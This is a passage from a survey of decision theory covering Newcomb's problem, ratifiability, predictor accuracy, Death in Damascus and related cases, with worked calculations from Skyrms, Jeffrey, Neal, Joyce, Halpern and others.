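The agent begins certain that the demon is right, so the two mismatched outcomes have probability zero. That probability can never rise. If it did, she would first give away a bet that pays $1 if the demon is wrong, since she thinks it worthless, and then buy it back at a positive price once she gave a mismatch some positive probability. The bettor who traded with her would profit whatever happened. So she must remain certain throughout deliberation that the prediction matches the act, and the evidential values stay at 1 for Act 1 and 2 for Act 2, including in the limit.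 The causal expected utilities differ from these whichever act she settles on. They are 1 for Act 1 and 0 for Act 2 if she ends by doing Act 1, and 0 and 2 if she ends by doing Act 2. In the first case, causal decision theory favors Act 1 while evidential decision theory favors Act 2.

Jeffrey had a model in which they do agree, and it shows how much depends on the predictor being perfect. In *Decision* the agent's choice and the predictor's prediction are two independent draws from one urn, which contains one-box and two-box tickets in an unknown proportion. If the agent at first finds every proportion equally likely, her own draw is fairly good evidence of the predictor's. The opaque box is empty with probability 2/3 if she takes both boxes and 1/3 if she takes one. As she deliberates, she becomes surer of the proportion, and her draw becomes weaker evidence of the predictor's. Once the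 gap between the two probabilities falls below 0.001, taking both boxes has the higher evidential value. In Jeffrey's version she is by then about 99.9% sure what she will do, and the result is the same whether she has been leaning towards one box or both.

This works only while the urn may contain both sorts of ticket. An agent who is certain that the predictor is perfect must think that all the tickets are alike. The gap then stays at 1, so one-boxing has the higher evidential value right up to the moment of decision. Jeffrey found it very hard to take such certainty seriously as a real possibility. Sobel objected that this whole line of defence was designed around Newcomb's problem, where the act that causal theorists favour is also dominant. A dominant act must have the higher evidential value once the acts stop being evidence about the states, but neither act in the Nice Demon or the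 cinema case is dominant.

Shin (1991), in *A reconstruction of Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability in terms of counterfactual beliefs*, formalises Jeffrey's notion and derives the same structure more directly from a theory of what agents believe would happen in situations that do not arise. With suitable formalisations and certain restrictions on agents' beliefs, Jeffrey's theory and causal decision theory still coincide. This is compatible with Skyrms's result, which concerns *every* coherent starting point. Skyrms allows that someone might argue that the right kind of agent would never start from the beliefs in his example; anyone arguing this would have to explain what is wrong with being certain that a demon is right.

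### What an agent knows about her own choice

So far the agent has not known in advance what sort of chooser she is. Skyrms next supposes that she knows she will maximise causal expected utility, and this assumption has surprisingly large effects.

Before deciding, she will receive one of finitely many possible pieces of information, perhaps from an experiment or from thinking. She will update on it and then do whatever has the highest causal expected utility. She knows all this now, and she also knows which act she would do after each piece of information, including how she would break a tie. Skyrms's *ratifiability lemma* implies that, under these conditions, she is already certain that she will do an act that is ratifiable by her present probabilities.

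This is because she will do an act only after certain pieces of information, and after each of them that act will be the best available. Learning only that she does the act would amount to learning that one of those pieces of information had arrived, without learning which. The act is still best when she does not know which, because its expected advantage over a rival is an average of its advantages in the separate cases. If it beats a rival by 4 in one case and by 1 in another, and the two are equally likely, it beats the rival by 2.5 overall. So any act she thinks she might do is best on the supposition that she does it, which makes it ratifiable, and any act that is not ratifiable must have probability zero.

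In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable act. An agent with this self-knowledge is therefore certain, before she deliberates, that she will take both boxes and that the opaque box is empty. She gives taking one box probability zero, so q(one | one) is undefined, and so is the evidential value of one-boxing. She cannot infer that one-boxers like her get a million, because her probabilities don't determine what would be true if she were one. Evidential decision theory cannot recommend one-boxing to her, and it no longer conflicts with causal decision theory in this problem.

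The lemma need not trouble a one-boxer. It concerns an agent who is certain that she will maximise *causal* expected utility, and an evidential decision theorist does not expect that of herself. She may be just as certain that she will take one box, in which case two-boxing has no defined evidential value. The lemma shows that causal theorists who know themselves never have to choose between the two kinds of expected payoff in this problem, but it gives nobody a reason to become a causal theorist.

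Jeffrey reached a related conclusion by a different route, and came to doubt that Newcomb's problem is a decision problem at all. An ordinary problem specifies how likely each state is given each act, and leaves open how likely the acts are, since that is what deliberation will change. In *Decision* he argues that Newcomb's problem specifies too much, because it also makes the state a reliable sign of the act. The four conditional probabilities together fix the odds on the agent's own choice:

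P(both) / P(one) = [P(both | empty) × P(empty | one)] / [P(one | empty) × P(empty | both)]

If the predictor is 99% reliable in all these respects, the right-hand side is (0.99 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.99), which is 1. The agent would then have to consider the two acts equally likely for as long as she accepted these figures. The formula is correct, but the objection applies only if she must keep all four figures fixed. The predictor's accuracy about one-boxers and about two-boxers gives her the probability of an empty box given each act. She can keep those probabilities fixed while the probability that she takes both boxes, given an empty box, changes as she makes up her mind. Jeffrey thinks ordinary decision problems work this way.

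In the Mean Demon, the agent cannot have the self-knowledge that the lemma requires. No pure act is ratifiable, so every pure act would have to have probability zero, although she must do one of them. Skyrms finds that the contradiction disappears if she no longer knows how she would break a tie, but only at one value of her probabilities. Let x be her probability of doing Act 1, and so also her probability that the demon predicted it. Act 1 is worth −50x and Act 2 is worth −100(1 − x), and these are equal only when x is 2/3. Both acts then maximise expected utility, so she can know that she will maximise without knowing which act she will do. At any other value of x, one act is strictly better, and she cannot be sure of doing it without changing the probabilities that made it better.

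*Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) turns this consistency requirement into a condition on when to act. An agent should always *evaluate* her acts by their present causal expected utility, but she should *act* on that evaluation only if it is compatible with being confident that she will do what maximises expected utility. In the Mean Demon case, an agent who is 90% sure that she will do Act 2 values Act 1 at −5 and Act 2 at −90. She has an excellent reason to do Act 1, but only as long as she does not expect to act on it.

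## What it means for a predictor to be accurate

Skyrms's demons never make mistakes. For a predictor that sometimes does, "right 99% of the time" can mean several things, and what the agent should do can depend on which one is meant.

### Three kinds of accuracy

*Overall accuracy* is the share of all predictions that are right. For each act *a*, *conditional accuracy*, q(a | a), is the probability that the prediction is right given that the agent performs *a*. A predictor has *counterfactual accuracy* about an agent if it would also have been right had she acted otherwise.

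A predictor in Newcomb's problem that predicts two-boxing for everyone has an overall accuracy of 99% if 99 people in 100 take both boxes. Its conditional accuracy is 100% for people who take both boxes and zero for people who take one. It has no counterfactual accuracy about a two-boxer, because it would still have predicted two-boxing if she had taken one box. The opaque box is always empty. An agent who knows only the 99% figure and follows the correct-prediction rule takes one box and gets nothing. If she knew how the predictor worked, she would take both, whichever decision theory she held.

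In *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975), Levi read the claim that the predictor is highly accurate as a claim about overall accuracy. Overall accuracy is little guide to conditional accuracy when far more people choose one act than the other. Evidential value depends on conditional accuracy, so Levi concluded that the problem as stated has no determinate solution.

*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) reports a related point of Levi's. "Right 90% of the time" is naturally read to mean that when the predictor says "one box", the person takes one box 90% of the time. A predictor can be accurate in this sense without foreseeing 90% of one-boxers, for example if a million people play and it says "one box" about only 100 of them.

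| | Predictor says "one box" | Predictor says "two boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | 90 | 99,990 |
| **Take both boxes** | 10 | 899,910 |

The predictor is right 90% of the time whichever prediction it makes, but it correctly predicted only 90 of the 100,080 one-boxers. Taking one box therefore has an evidential value of about $899, compared with about $1,011 for taking both, so even an evidential decision theorist takes both.

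Neal thinks the natural remedy is to state the problem in terms of conditional accuracy, since that measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many people choose each act. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that the problem is more fundamental, because the arguments for taking one box and for taking two assume different probabilistic relations between choice and prediction. On Neal's reading, one of these relations is conditional accuracy and the other is statistical independence. He objects that independence would leave the predictor with no skill. Causal decision theorists don't need to assume independence, since their formula doesn't use the conditional probabilities.

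Perfect conditional accuracy does not guarantee counterfactual accuracy. Suppose everyone born north of a river takes one box, everyone born south of it takes both, and the predictor looks only at birthplaces. It is right about every one-boxer and every two-boxer. But if a northerner had taken both boxes, she would still have been born in the north, and the predictor would have been wrong about her.

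### What a misjudgement costs

Evidential value depends only on the payoffs and the conditional probabilities q(p | a), so an agent can work out how much error the correct-prediction rule tolerates without settling what would have happened otherwise. She starts with the payoff for a correct prediction and subtracts what she expects to lose through wrong ones:

V(a) = u(a, a) − L(a)

L(a) = Σ q(p | a) · [u(a, a) − u(a, p)], summing over every p other than a.

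L(a) is the *misjudgement loss* of act a. It is the sum, over all wrong predictions, of the prediction's probability multiplied by the amount it reduces the payoff. The loss is negative if the agent gains, on average, when the predictor misjudges her.

Let a be the act that the correct-prediction rule picks. It also has the highest evidential value exactly when, for every alternative b,

u(a, a) − u(b, b) ≥ L(a) − L(b).

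The left side is a's lead over b when the predictor foresees each act. The right side is how much more a loses through misjudgement than b does. If the predictor never errs, or if every act loses the same amount through misjudgement, the condition holds automatically.

In Newcomb's problem, when the prediction is correct, taking one box leads by $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $999,000. Let e be the probability of error, the same for both acts. A misjudged one-boxer loses $1,000,000, so L(one) is 1,000,000e. A misjudged two-boxer gains $1,000,000, so L(both) is −1,000,000e. The rule therefore picks the act with the higher evidential value as long as 2,000,000e is less than 999,000, which gives the 50.05% accuracy threshold. If the large prize were ten times the small one, the accuracy would have to exceed 55%.

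When the two error rates differ, only their average matters, as Lewis noted for the prisoner's dilemma. Neal tests this with a predictor who recognises 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. The average accuracy is 55%, and taking one box has the higher evidential value, at $200,000 to $101,000. He wonders whether people who call themselves evidential decision theorists would give up $1,000 to take only a box that has an 80% chance of being empty. He supposes some would, since it roughly doubles their chance of the million.

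Other payoffs leave almost no room for error. Suppose that a risky act pays 10 if the predictor foresees it and −1,000 if the predictor misjudges the agent, while a safe act pays 9 whatever the prediction. The correct-prediction rule picks the risky act, since 10 is more than 9. Its lead is 1, and each misjudgement costs 1,010, so

V(risky) = 10 − 1,010e

which is more than 9 only if e is below 1 in 1,010. A predictor who errs about risk-takers once in a thousand times is already too unreliable, because the risky act is then worth 8.99. Overall accuracy is an especially poor guide here. If one person in a thousand takes the risk and the predictor says "safe" about everybody, it is right 99.9% of the time and every risk-taker loses 1,000.

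### How errors change which acts are ratifiable

Error affects ratifiability differently, because the agent now compares two acts given the same beliefs about the prediction. With two acts and an equal error e, act a is ratifiable when

(1 − e) · [u(a, a) − u(b, a)] + e · [u(a, b) − u(b, b)] ≥ 0.

The first bracket is a's advantage over b if the predictor foresaw a, and the second is a's advantage if the predictor wrongly expected b. The table uses Skyrms's payoffs for the demons, in which the Nice Demon gives 1 or 2 for a correctly predicted act and the Mean Demon takes away 50 or 100.

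| Problem | Act the agent supposes she does | Its advantage over the other act | Ratifiable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | One box | −1,000 | Never |
| | Both boxes | 1,000 | Always |
| **Nice Demon** | Act 1 | 1 − 3e | e is at most 1/3 |
| | Act 2 | 2 − 3e | e is at most 2/3 |
| **Mean Demon** | Act 1 | 150e − 50 | e is at least 1/3 |
| | Act 2 | 150e − 100 | e is at least 2/3 |

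The perfect Nice Demon leaves the agent with two ratifiable acts, and the perfect Mean Demon leaves her with none. If the demon's error rate is above 1/3 but below 1/2, so that it still predicts better than a coin flip, each problem has exactly one ratifiable act. This is Act 2 for the Nice Demon and Act 1 for the Mean Demon. The correct-prediction rule picks the same acts.

As the error approaches 1/2, the agent's choice gives her less evidence about the prediction, and the test comes closer to a comparison of how well each act does when both predictions are equally likely. In the two demon problems, the act that does best on that comparison also has the best payoff when correctly predicted. In Newcomb's problem, that act is two-boxing, so the correct-prediction rule and ratifiability conflict however often the predictor errs.

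If the predictor's error rate differs between acts, whether an act is ratifiable depends only on the error rate for that act. In the Nice Demon, Act 1 is ratifiable whenever the demon misjudges at most a third of the people who do Act 1, even if it misjudges everyone who does Act 2.

### Predicting from categories of people

These thresholds use the agent's own conditional probabilities, and it is unclear when a predictor's record justifies adopting them. In August 2026, Neal approached this question by working out how someone could build a Newcomb predictor.

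The more practical of his two designs sorts people into categories, using facts such as age, birthplace or brain volume. The predictor finds out how often people in each category take one box and bases its predictions on those rates. In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor goes with the majority in each group, it is correct for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To equalise the two figures, it must make some predictions at random. It predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a randomly chosen 13.9% of the larger group, and is then correct for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

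The predictor would have to deceive people to collect its data. People may not do what they say they would do, so the predictor has to put them in front of real boxes and persuade them, with fake testimonials if necessary, that it already has a certain accuracy. It adjusts the accuracy it claims until it can achieve that figure. Neal regards these as ordinary practical difficulties, and this is his answer to philosophers who call Newcomb's problem science fiction.

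He counts a problem as a genuine Newcomb problem only if nothing the agent knows shifts her probability that the prediction is right, given her act. This includes what she knows about her own deliberation. The philosophy student who can tell in advance that her box is almost certainly empty fails this condition, because she knows both her category and how its members choose. An agent who knows how the categories work but not which one she is in can meet it.

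In an intermediate case, an agent knows her category but has little idea how its members choose. Her own choice is then evidence about how the others choose, and so about the prediction. Neal calculates what the agent should believe when there are two categories, the predictor is right 70% of the time about each act, and she starts with no view about how common one-boxing is. If the categories are equally large, her probability that the prediction about her is right should be 70%. If one category contains 80% of people and the other 20%, that probability should be about 72% for someone in the larger category and 63% for someone in the smaller one.

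The condition is most likely to fail when the agent knows something the predictor doesn't. An agent who thinks of an unusually clever argument for taking both boxes may doubt that a predictor who knows only her age and birthplace foresaw it. Neal accepts that whether real people would satisfy the condition is an empirical question, and his results do not show that they would. He needs only the weaker claim that we can easily imagine a case in which the condition holds without any fantastic technology.

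### Should the agent take both boxes?

Neal thinks that an agent facing a category predictor should take both boxes. To persuade one-boxers, he begins with a case where nearly everyone agrees with causal decision theorists. A lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking is harmless. Someone who enjoys smoking should smoke. Evidential decision theorists can agree, because the desire is already evidence of the lesion and smoking adds no more, as Nozick noted about his gene. Philosophers call this argument the *tickle defence*.

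Neal then changes the case so that everyone wants to smoke, and the lesion instead makes people favour a decision theory that recommends smoking. Wanting to smoke is now no sign of the lesion, and deciding to smoke really is bad news, but Neal would still smoke.

His next step, the *impersonal Newcomb problem*, resembles the predictor who says "two boxes" about everyone. The predictor fills the opaque box for every participant if most people would take one box, and for nobody if most would take both. Participants know the size of the majority, say 80%, but not which act it favours. Suppose that an agent considers both possibilities equally likely at first and thinks of herself as typical. If she takes one box, her probability that the majority does the same is

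(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

If she takes both boxes, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.8 that most participants take both. Her probability that the predictor is right is therefore 80% conditional on either act, and evidential decision theorists would take one box, because they value that at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000. But the predictor is right about everyone who does one of the acts and wrong about everyone who does the other. Either all the participants get the million or none do, and either way the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers.

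This is a good argument against inferring from the agent's own conditional probabilities that one-boxers will end up richer than the two-boxers around them. It is weaker against one-boxing in the standard problem, where one-boxers do end up richer. With Neal's 77% predictor, one-boxers average $770,000 and two-boxers average $231,000. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price defend one-boxing because it has the better average return, and Neal notes that their argument should work equally well for a predictor that is right 51% of the time.

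He replies that the average difference comes from causes the agent cannot change. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor might rely on church membership, library loans or bowling scores. If the agent knew exactly how these were connected with her choice and with the prediction, she would take both boxes, whatever the connections were. So she should also take both when she doesn't know them. The philosopher John Pollock argued similarly about a predictor who reads a gene. The agent would take both boxes whichever version of the gene a test revealed, so she doesn't need to wait for the test.

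Ahmed rejects this step because the agent's choice is a sign of what is in the box only before the test. She therefore faces different problems before and after it, and can reasonably choose differently in them. Assuming that this change is irrelevant unless she also learns something about causes would beg the question against evidential decision theory. Ahmed is right that Pollock's argument needs this assumption. His reply removes an objection to one-boxing, but the positive case for one-boxing still rests on the average returns.

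Evidential decision theorists have also challenged the altered lesion case. Ellery Eells held that a lesion could affect what rational people believe and want, but not which decision rule they use, since they would all use the correct one. If so, the tickle defence would still work. Neal answers that people who try hard to be rational have disagreed about decision theory for decades, which means that many of them must be mistaken, and a predictor could exploit whatever inclines them toward one view or the other.

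In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) give perhaps the simplest defence of using conditional probabilities. An agent who wants to know how much she would get from an act should look only at the possibilities in which she does it, and q(p | a) is the probability of each prediction within those possibilities. They think it is far from clear that reasoning this way is irrational, although they reject evidential decision theory because of a different case.

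In that case, a captive called John sees a red light, which is a fairly reliable sign that a coin has landed tails and that his captors will torture him. He can pay $1 to make the light red in any later round. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he decides the same way each time. If he pays, the light he sees now may be red because he paid in an earlier round, so it is weaker evidence of torture. Under evidential decision theory, he should pay, though paying does not change how the coin landed. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the result depends on a disputed view about evidence and memory loss.

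### Predicting by simulating the agent

Neal doubts that categories could ever make a predictor right 99.99% of the time. Some people's choices depend on whether a particular memory surfaces or a pencil breaks. To predict those choices, the predictor would have to scan the person's brain and simulate her thoughts and the room she is in, in detail. Nobody can do this, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, but Neal supposes that a close one is possible. He also assumes *functionalism*, the view that anything that works the way a mind does is a mind. The simulated person is then conscious and believes she is choosing between real boxes, so an agent facing such a predictor cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation.

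This changes the causal calculation. If she is the real agent, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, it causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real agent's box. With a probability of 1/2 for each, taking one box is better by

½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = 499,500

and causal decision theorists take one box. The calculation assumes that a simulated agent wants the real one to get the money. If she cared only about herself, she would ignore the possibility of being simulated, since nothing she did in that case would benefit her, and she would take both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who may well be the real agent.

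He concedes that this may no longer be Newcomb's problem, because the agent is no longer sure that the predictor has already filled the boxes. And if an accurate simulation could lack consciousness, he would treat it like a category predictor and take both boxes. His verdict therefore depends on how the predictor works, as a causal theorist's should, and can't be settled by its accuracy alone.

A single simulation may be unreliable, so the predictor might run several and go with the majority. Neal considers three simulations of an agent who takes one box with probability p, where each simulation randomises separately with the same p. At least two of the three take one box with probability 3p² − 2p³, so the real agent's expected payoff is

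1,000,000 × (3p² − 2p³) + 1,000 × (1 − p).

The agent's expected payoff is highest when p, her chance of taking only one box, is about 0.99983. A small chance of taking both boxes helps because she loses the million only if at least two of the three simulations take both, while she gains $1,000 whenever she takes both herself. The gain over always taking one box is only eight cents. With $100,000 in the transparent box, the best chance of taking both would be about 1.7%, and the gain would be about $843. Since the best policy requires the real agent and her simulations to act differently at times, Neal concludes that she should not think of herself and the simulations as one person making one choice.

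In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) investigate how far beliefs about being a simulation can reconcile causal decision theory with the policy that has the best expected payoff in advance. A policy here assigns a probability to each act. They calculate its payoff evidentially, by conditioning on the agent having that policy. The evidential calculation matters when the predictor reads the agent's DNA at birth, because a causal theorist planning at any later time would still favour taking two boxes.

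In one example, a predictor that is right 75% of the time is modeled as tossing a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and does what the simulation indicates. The agent might therefore be the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, or the simulation. Philosophers disagree about how likely each possibility is. Those who keep the probability of heads at 1/2 give her a 1/4 probability of being the simulation, and those who treat the three possibilities as equally likely give her 1/3. She takes one box either way, since the possible $1,000,000 far outweighs the $1,000.

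The general result covers much more complicated predictors. If others' behavior changes smoothly with the agent's policy (strictly, if the dependence is differentiable), she can always find beliefs about where she might be that make the best policy ratifiable. But a ratifiable policy need not be the best one. In one example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who has to choose twice with no memory of the first time and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Theodora's choices loosely follow Dorothea's policy. Dorothea's best policy, cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, is ratifiable, but so is her worst, cooperating with a probability of about 0.36.

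The method can also fail completely if the dependence has a jump. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one such problem, the best policy is not ratifiable under any beliefs that meet two modest conditions: the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to situations that cannot arise. Nozick's rule about coin-tossers introduces such a jump into Newcomb's problem. A predictor who enforced it perfectly would leave a million dollars for someone certain to take one box, and nothing for someone who had even a one-in-a-million chance of taking both.

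## Problems in which no act is ratifiable

An agent who expects to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem has no reason to change her mind. In some other problems, whatever she expects to do, expecting it gives her a reason to do something else. A prediction of her act is then *self-defeating*, because believing it would give her a reason to make it false.

### Death in Damascus

Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) quotes the best-known example, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for him tomorrow. The man rides to Aleppo overnight, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death had been surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

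Gibbard and Harper then suppose the man knows that Death fills in an appointment book weeks ahead, using highly reliable predictions, and that a person dies if and only if the book names the city they are in. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) makes the traveller a woman called Tereza, who values survival at 10 and death at 0, and loses 1 by making the journey.

| | Death predicted Damascus | Death predicted Aleppo |
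|---|---|---|
| **Stay in Damascus** | 0 | 10 |
| **Flee to Aleppo** | 9 | −1 |

The correct-prediction rule favours staying, because u(stay, stay) is 0 and u(flee, flee) is −1. If Death predicts correctly, Tereza dies either way, and fleeing also costs her the fare. Evidential decision theory favours staying too. If Death errs with probability e about either act, staying has an evidential value of 10e and fleeing has one of 10e − 1, so staying is better by 1, the cost of the journey, whatever the value of e.

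Neither act passes the ratifiability test. Let Death be right 99% of the time about each.

1. Suppose that Tereza stays. She should then be 99% sure that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, while fleeing would be worth 0.99 × 9 − 0.01 × 1 = 8.9. She would rather flee.
2. Suppose that she flees. She should then be 99% sure that Death will be in Aleppo. Fleeing is worth 0.01 × 9 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.9, while staying would be worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. She would rather stay.

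Even if Death is less reliable than this, neither act is ratifiable as long as his error rate is below 45%. Staying is ratifiable only if the rate is at least 45%, and fleeing only if it is at least 55%. The problem has the same structure as Skyrms's Mean Demon, except that the agent is trying to avoid a city instead of a penalty.

A problem can have no ratifiable act even if nobody makes a prediction. In the *Psychopath Button*, which the philosopher Andy Egan devised in 2007, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without psychopaths but would much rather live with them than die, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, values pressing at −1,000 if Paul is a psychopath and 100 if he isn't, and refraining at 0. If Paul supposes that he presses, he should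 be 90% sure that he is a psychopath, which makes pressing worth −890. If he supposes that he refrains, he should be only 5% sure, which makes pressing worth 45. Each act again looks worse than the other once he supposes that he does it.

Most people feel no such ambivalence and think that Paul should not press the button. Causal decision theory recommends pressing, because Paul starts out confident that he is not a psychopath and pressing has the higher expected payoff given those beliefs. Egan thought this was the wrong answer.

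### Leaving the choice to chance

Harper addressed this problem by allowing mixed acts. Without the fare, the two cities are symmetrical, and Tereza can now decide by tossing a coin whose result Death cannot foresee. If she supposes that she will toss it, she has no reason to think Death is more likely to be in one city than the other. Going to either city is then worth 5, and so is tossing the coin. Tossing the coin is therefore ratifiable, because no alternative is worth more.

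With the fare included, she needs a weighted coin. Let y be the probability that Death is in Aleppo. Staying is worth 10y and fleeing is worth 9(1 − y) − y, or 9 − 10y, so the two are equal when y is 0.45. If Death is right 99% of the time, and the chance that he predicted Aleppo rises linearly with her chance of going there, then y is 0.45 when she flees with a probability of about 0.449. Khan gives this probability as 0.474, but the two acts are not equal at that value.

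Halpern (2018) proved in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* that, under two assumptions, some pure or mixed act is ratifiable, at least when there are finitely many pure acts and relevant states of the world.

- *Randomising is free.* In any given state of the world, a mixed act leads to the outcomes of the pure acts in it, with the same probabilities as the mix, and has no other consequences.
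- *Randomising carries no extra evidence.* The probability of a state given a mixed act is the weighted average of its probabilities given the pure acts. If Tereza flees with probability 0.3, the probability that Death predicted Aleppo is 0.3 × q(flee | flee) + 0.7 × q(flee | stay).

We can see why this works by considering two pure acts. The mixed acts form a line from certainly staying to certainly fleeing. If Tereza supposes that she will certainly stay, she would rather flee, and if she supposes that she will certainly flee, she would rather stay. By the second assumption, her beliefs about Death change gradually along the line, so the advantage of fleeing falls gradually from positive to negative and must be zero somewhere. At that point the two pure acts tie, and by the first assumption every mix of them ties as well, so nothing beats the mixed act at that point.

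For any finite number of acts, Halpern uses a theorem about *fixed points*. A fixed point of a function is a value that the function maps to itself. The proof goes as follows:

1. Write each act, pure or mixed, as a list of probabilities. Together these lists form a solid shape that includes its own edges and has no dents or holes.
2. For each act x, work out what the agent would believe on the supposition that she does x, and collect the acts that are best by those beliefs. Call this collection f(x). An act is ratifiable exactly when x belongs to f(x).
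3. f(x) always contains at least one act. If it contains two, it also contains every mix of them, because randomising is free.
4. Because the agent's beliefs change continuously with x, the best acts have no sudden breaks of a kind that would let f skip over a match. More precisely, if a sequence of acts approaches x, and a best reply to each approaches y, then y is a best reply to x.
5. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem (1941) guarantees that under these conditions some x belongs to f(x).

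John Nash had used the same theorem to prove that every game with finitely many moves has an equilibrium if the players can randomise.

The second assumption fails in Halpern's counterexample. An extremely accurate predictor puts $1,000 in either a red box or a blue box, whichever it expects the agent not to take. With only this rule, neither definite choice is ratifiable, but tossing a fair coin is. In the counterexample, the predictor also puts the money in the red box whenever it expects the agent to randomise, whatever odds she uses. If she supposes that she randomises, the money is almost certainly in the red box, and she would do better to take that box outright. But if she supposes that she takes the red box outright, the money is almost certainly in the blue one. Red's advantage over blue is therefore close to $1,000 whenever her probability of taking red is below 1, and it jumps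 to nearly −$1,000 at 1 without ever being zero.

The philosopher Reed Richter showed in 1984 that a charge for randomising can also leave the agent without a ratifiable act. Harper called problems with no ratifiable act "genuinely pathological" and was content for causal decision theory to recommend nothing in them. Halpern doesn't consider a charge for randomising pathological, because randomising takes mental effort. In rock-paper-scissors, even a tiny fee for randomising removes the equilibrium. A player who randomises could avoid the fee by playing the best reply to her opponent's most likely move, and no pair of definite moves is stable.

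Harper's repair works for an agent who has a private coin and faces a predictor who doesn't penalize her for using it. Both conditions depend on her circumstances, and she can't bring them about by being rational.

### Deliberation that ends in indecision

In Skyrms's model of deliberation, mixed probabilities instead measure how likely the agent thinks she is to do each act, so she doesn't need a coin to randomize. She calculates each act's causal expected utility, becomes more confident that she will do the acts that look better than average, revises her beliefs about the prediction to match, and calculates again. She stops when another round would change nothing.

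Suppose that Tereza thinks Death is infallible and starts out 80% sure that she will flee. Death is then probably in Aleppo, so staying is worth 8 and fleeing only 1, and she leans towards staying. If her confidence that she will flee falls to 30%, staying is worth 3 and fleeing 6, so she leans back towards fleeing. She settles at 45%, where both acts are worth 4.5. According to Armendt, an agent who adjusts continuously will approach this point without oscillating. An agent who adjusts in jumps may swing back and forth, but she will also reach it if the swings shrink suitably.

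Joyce (2012) argues in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* that a rational agent has to reach such an equilibrium before acting. A blackjack player who can look at her face-down card without penalty would be foolish to ask for another without looking. An agent who notices that one act looks better to her has also gained information without penalty, about what she will do and therefore about what someone predicted or what sort of person she is.

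Joyce's example is another of Egan's cases, the *Murder Lesion*. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Shooting is worth 10 if she hits and −30 if she misses, and refraining is worth 0. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes people more inclined to shoot and certain to miss, and people without it always hit. At first she puts her chance of having the lesion at 20%, so shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. But finding that she favours shooting is evidence that she has the lesion, so she raises her estimate. Her deliberation settles when she puts the chance at 25%, because shooting is then worth 0, the same as refraining.

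At that point, Joyce thinks, she may shoot, refrain or toss a coin of any bias. She has no more reason to choose the ratifiable mixed act than any of the others, since they all have the same expected utility. She knows that she will regret shooting once she decides on it, but she doesn't know that the regret will be *warranted*. Given her present beliefs, there is a 25% chance that shooting would be the mistake and a 75% chance that refraining would be. Her expected utilities already reflect what she might learn from each decision, so marking an act down for being unratifiable would count the same consideration twice.

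Joyce contrasts this with a 2008 proposal by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, who also wants agents to deliberate to equilibrium but thinks causal decision theory needs an extra principle to require it. Arntzenius held that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. Joyce thinks the requirement to use all the available evidence already leads to equilibrium, and that foreseeable regret is sometimes unavoidable. Armendt's answer to Egan is even simpler. Shooting is the right act given the agent's first beliefs, but noticing this changes her beliefs, and shooting may then stop being the right act. On Armendt's account, Egan mistakenly applies the first verdict to the later choice.

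These replies are consistent, but Joyce's permissiveness is hard to accept when the evidence is strong. In Solomon's version of the Psychopath Button, Paul's deliberation ends with about a 5% probability that he will press. On Joyce's view he may then press, even though 90% of the people who press die. Joyce considers a Murder Lesion case in which deciding to shoot makes the agent more than 99.9% sure that she will miss, and replies that people who refrain almost always pass up a golden opportunity. Someone who already accepts causal decision theory can say this, but an evidential decision theorist will reply that the agent is choosing whether to join the people who shoot or the people who refrain.

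Being undecided also doesn't determine what an agent does. Tereza will be in one city or the other tomorrow, and a 45% probability of fleeing doesn't settle which. Schwarz objects in *Decision problems without equilibria* that decision theory should connect agents' beliefs and desires with their behaviour, "not just with their beliefs about what they ...". Joyce addresses this by letting Tereza pick one of the tied acts by any method she likes. This makes the choice between the acts arbitrary, and it assumes that the method of picking makes no difference.

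A case by the philosopher Arif Ahmed challenges that assumption. Tereza can stay, flee or let a magic coin choose her city, and Death can predict neither the coin's result nor whether she will use it. Ahmed thinks she should obviously use the coin, and pay for it if necessary, because without it she is almost certain to die. But if deliberation has left her evenly split between staying and fleeing, she thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving in either city, so the coin offers no improvement. Solomon defends her indifference on the grounds that her chance of dying in a given city is already either 0 or 1, and replacing it with one half is as likely to hurt her as to help her. That is correct given her beliefs at equilibrium. Still, among many such travellers, about half of those who used the coin would survive, and hardly any of the others would.

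### When indecision is no refuge

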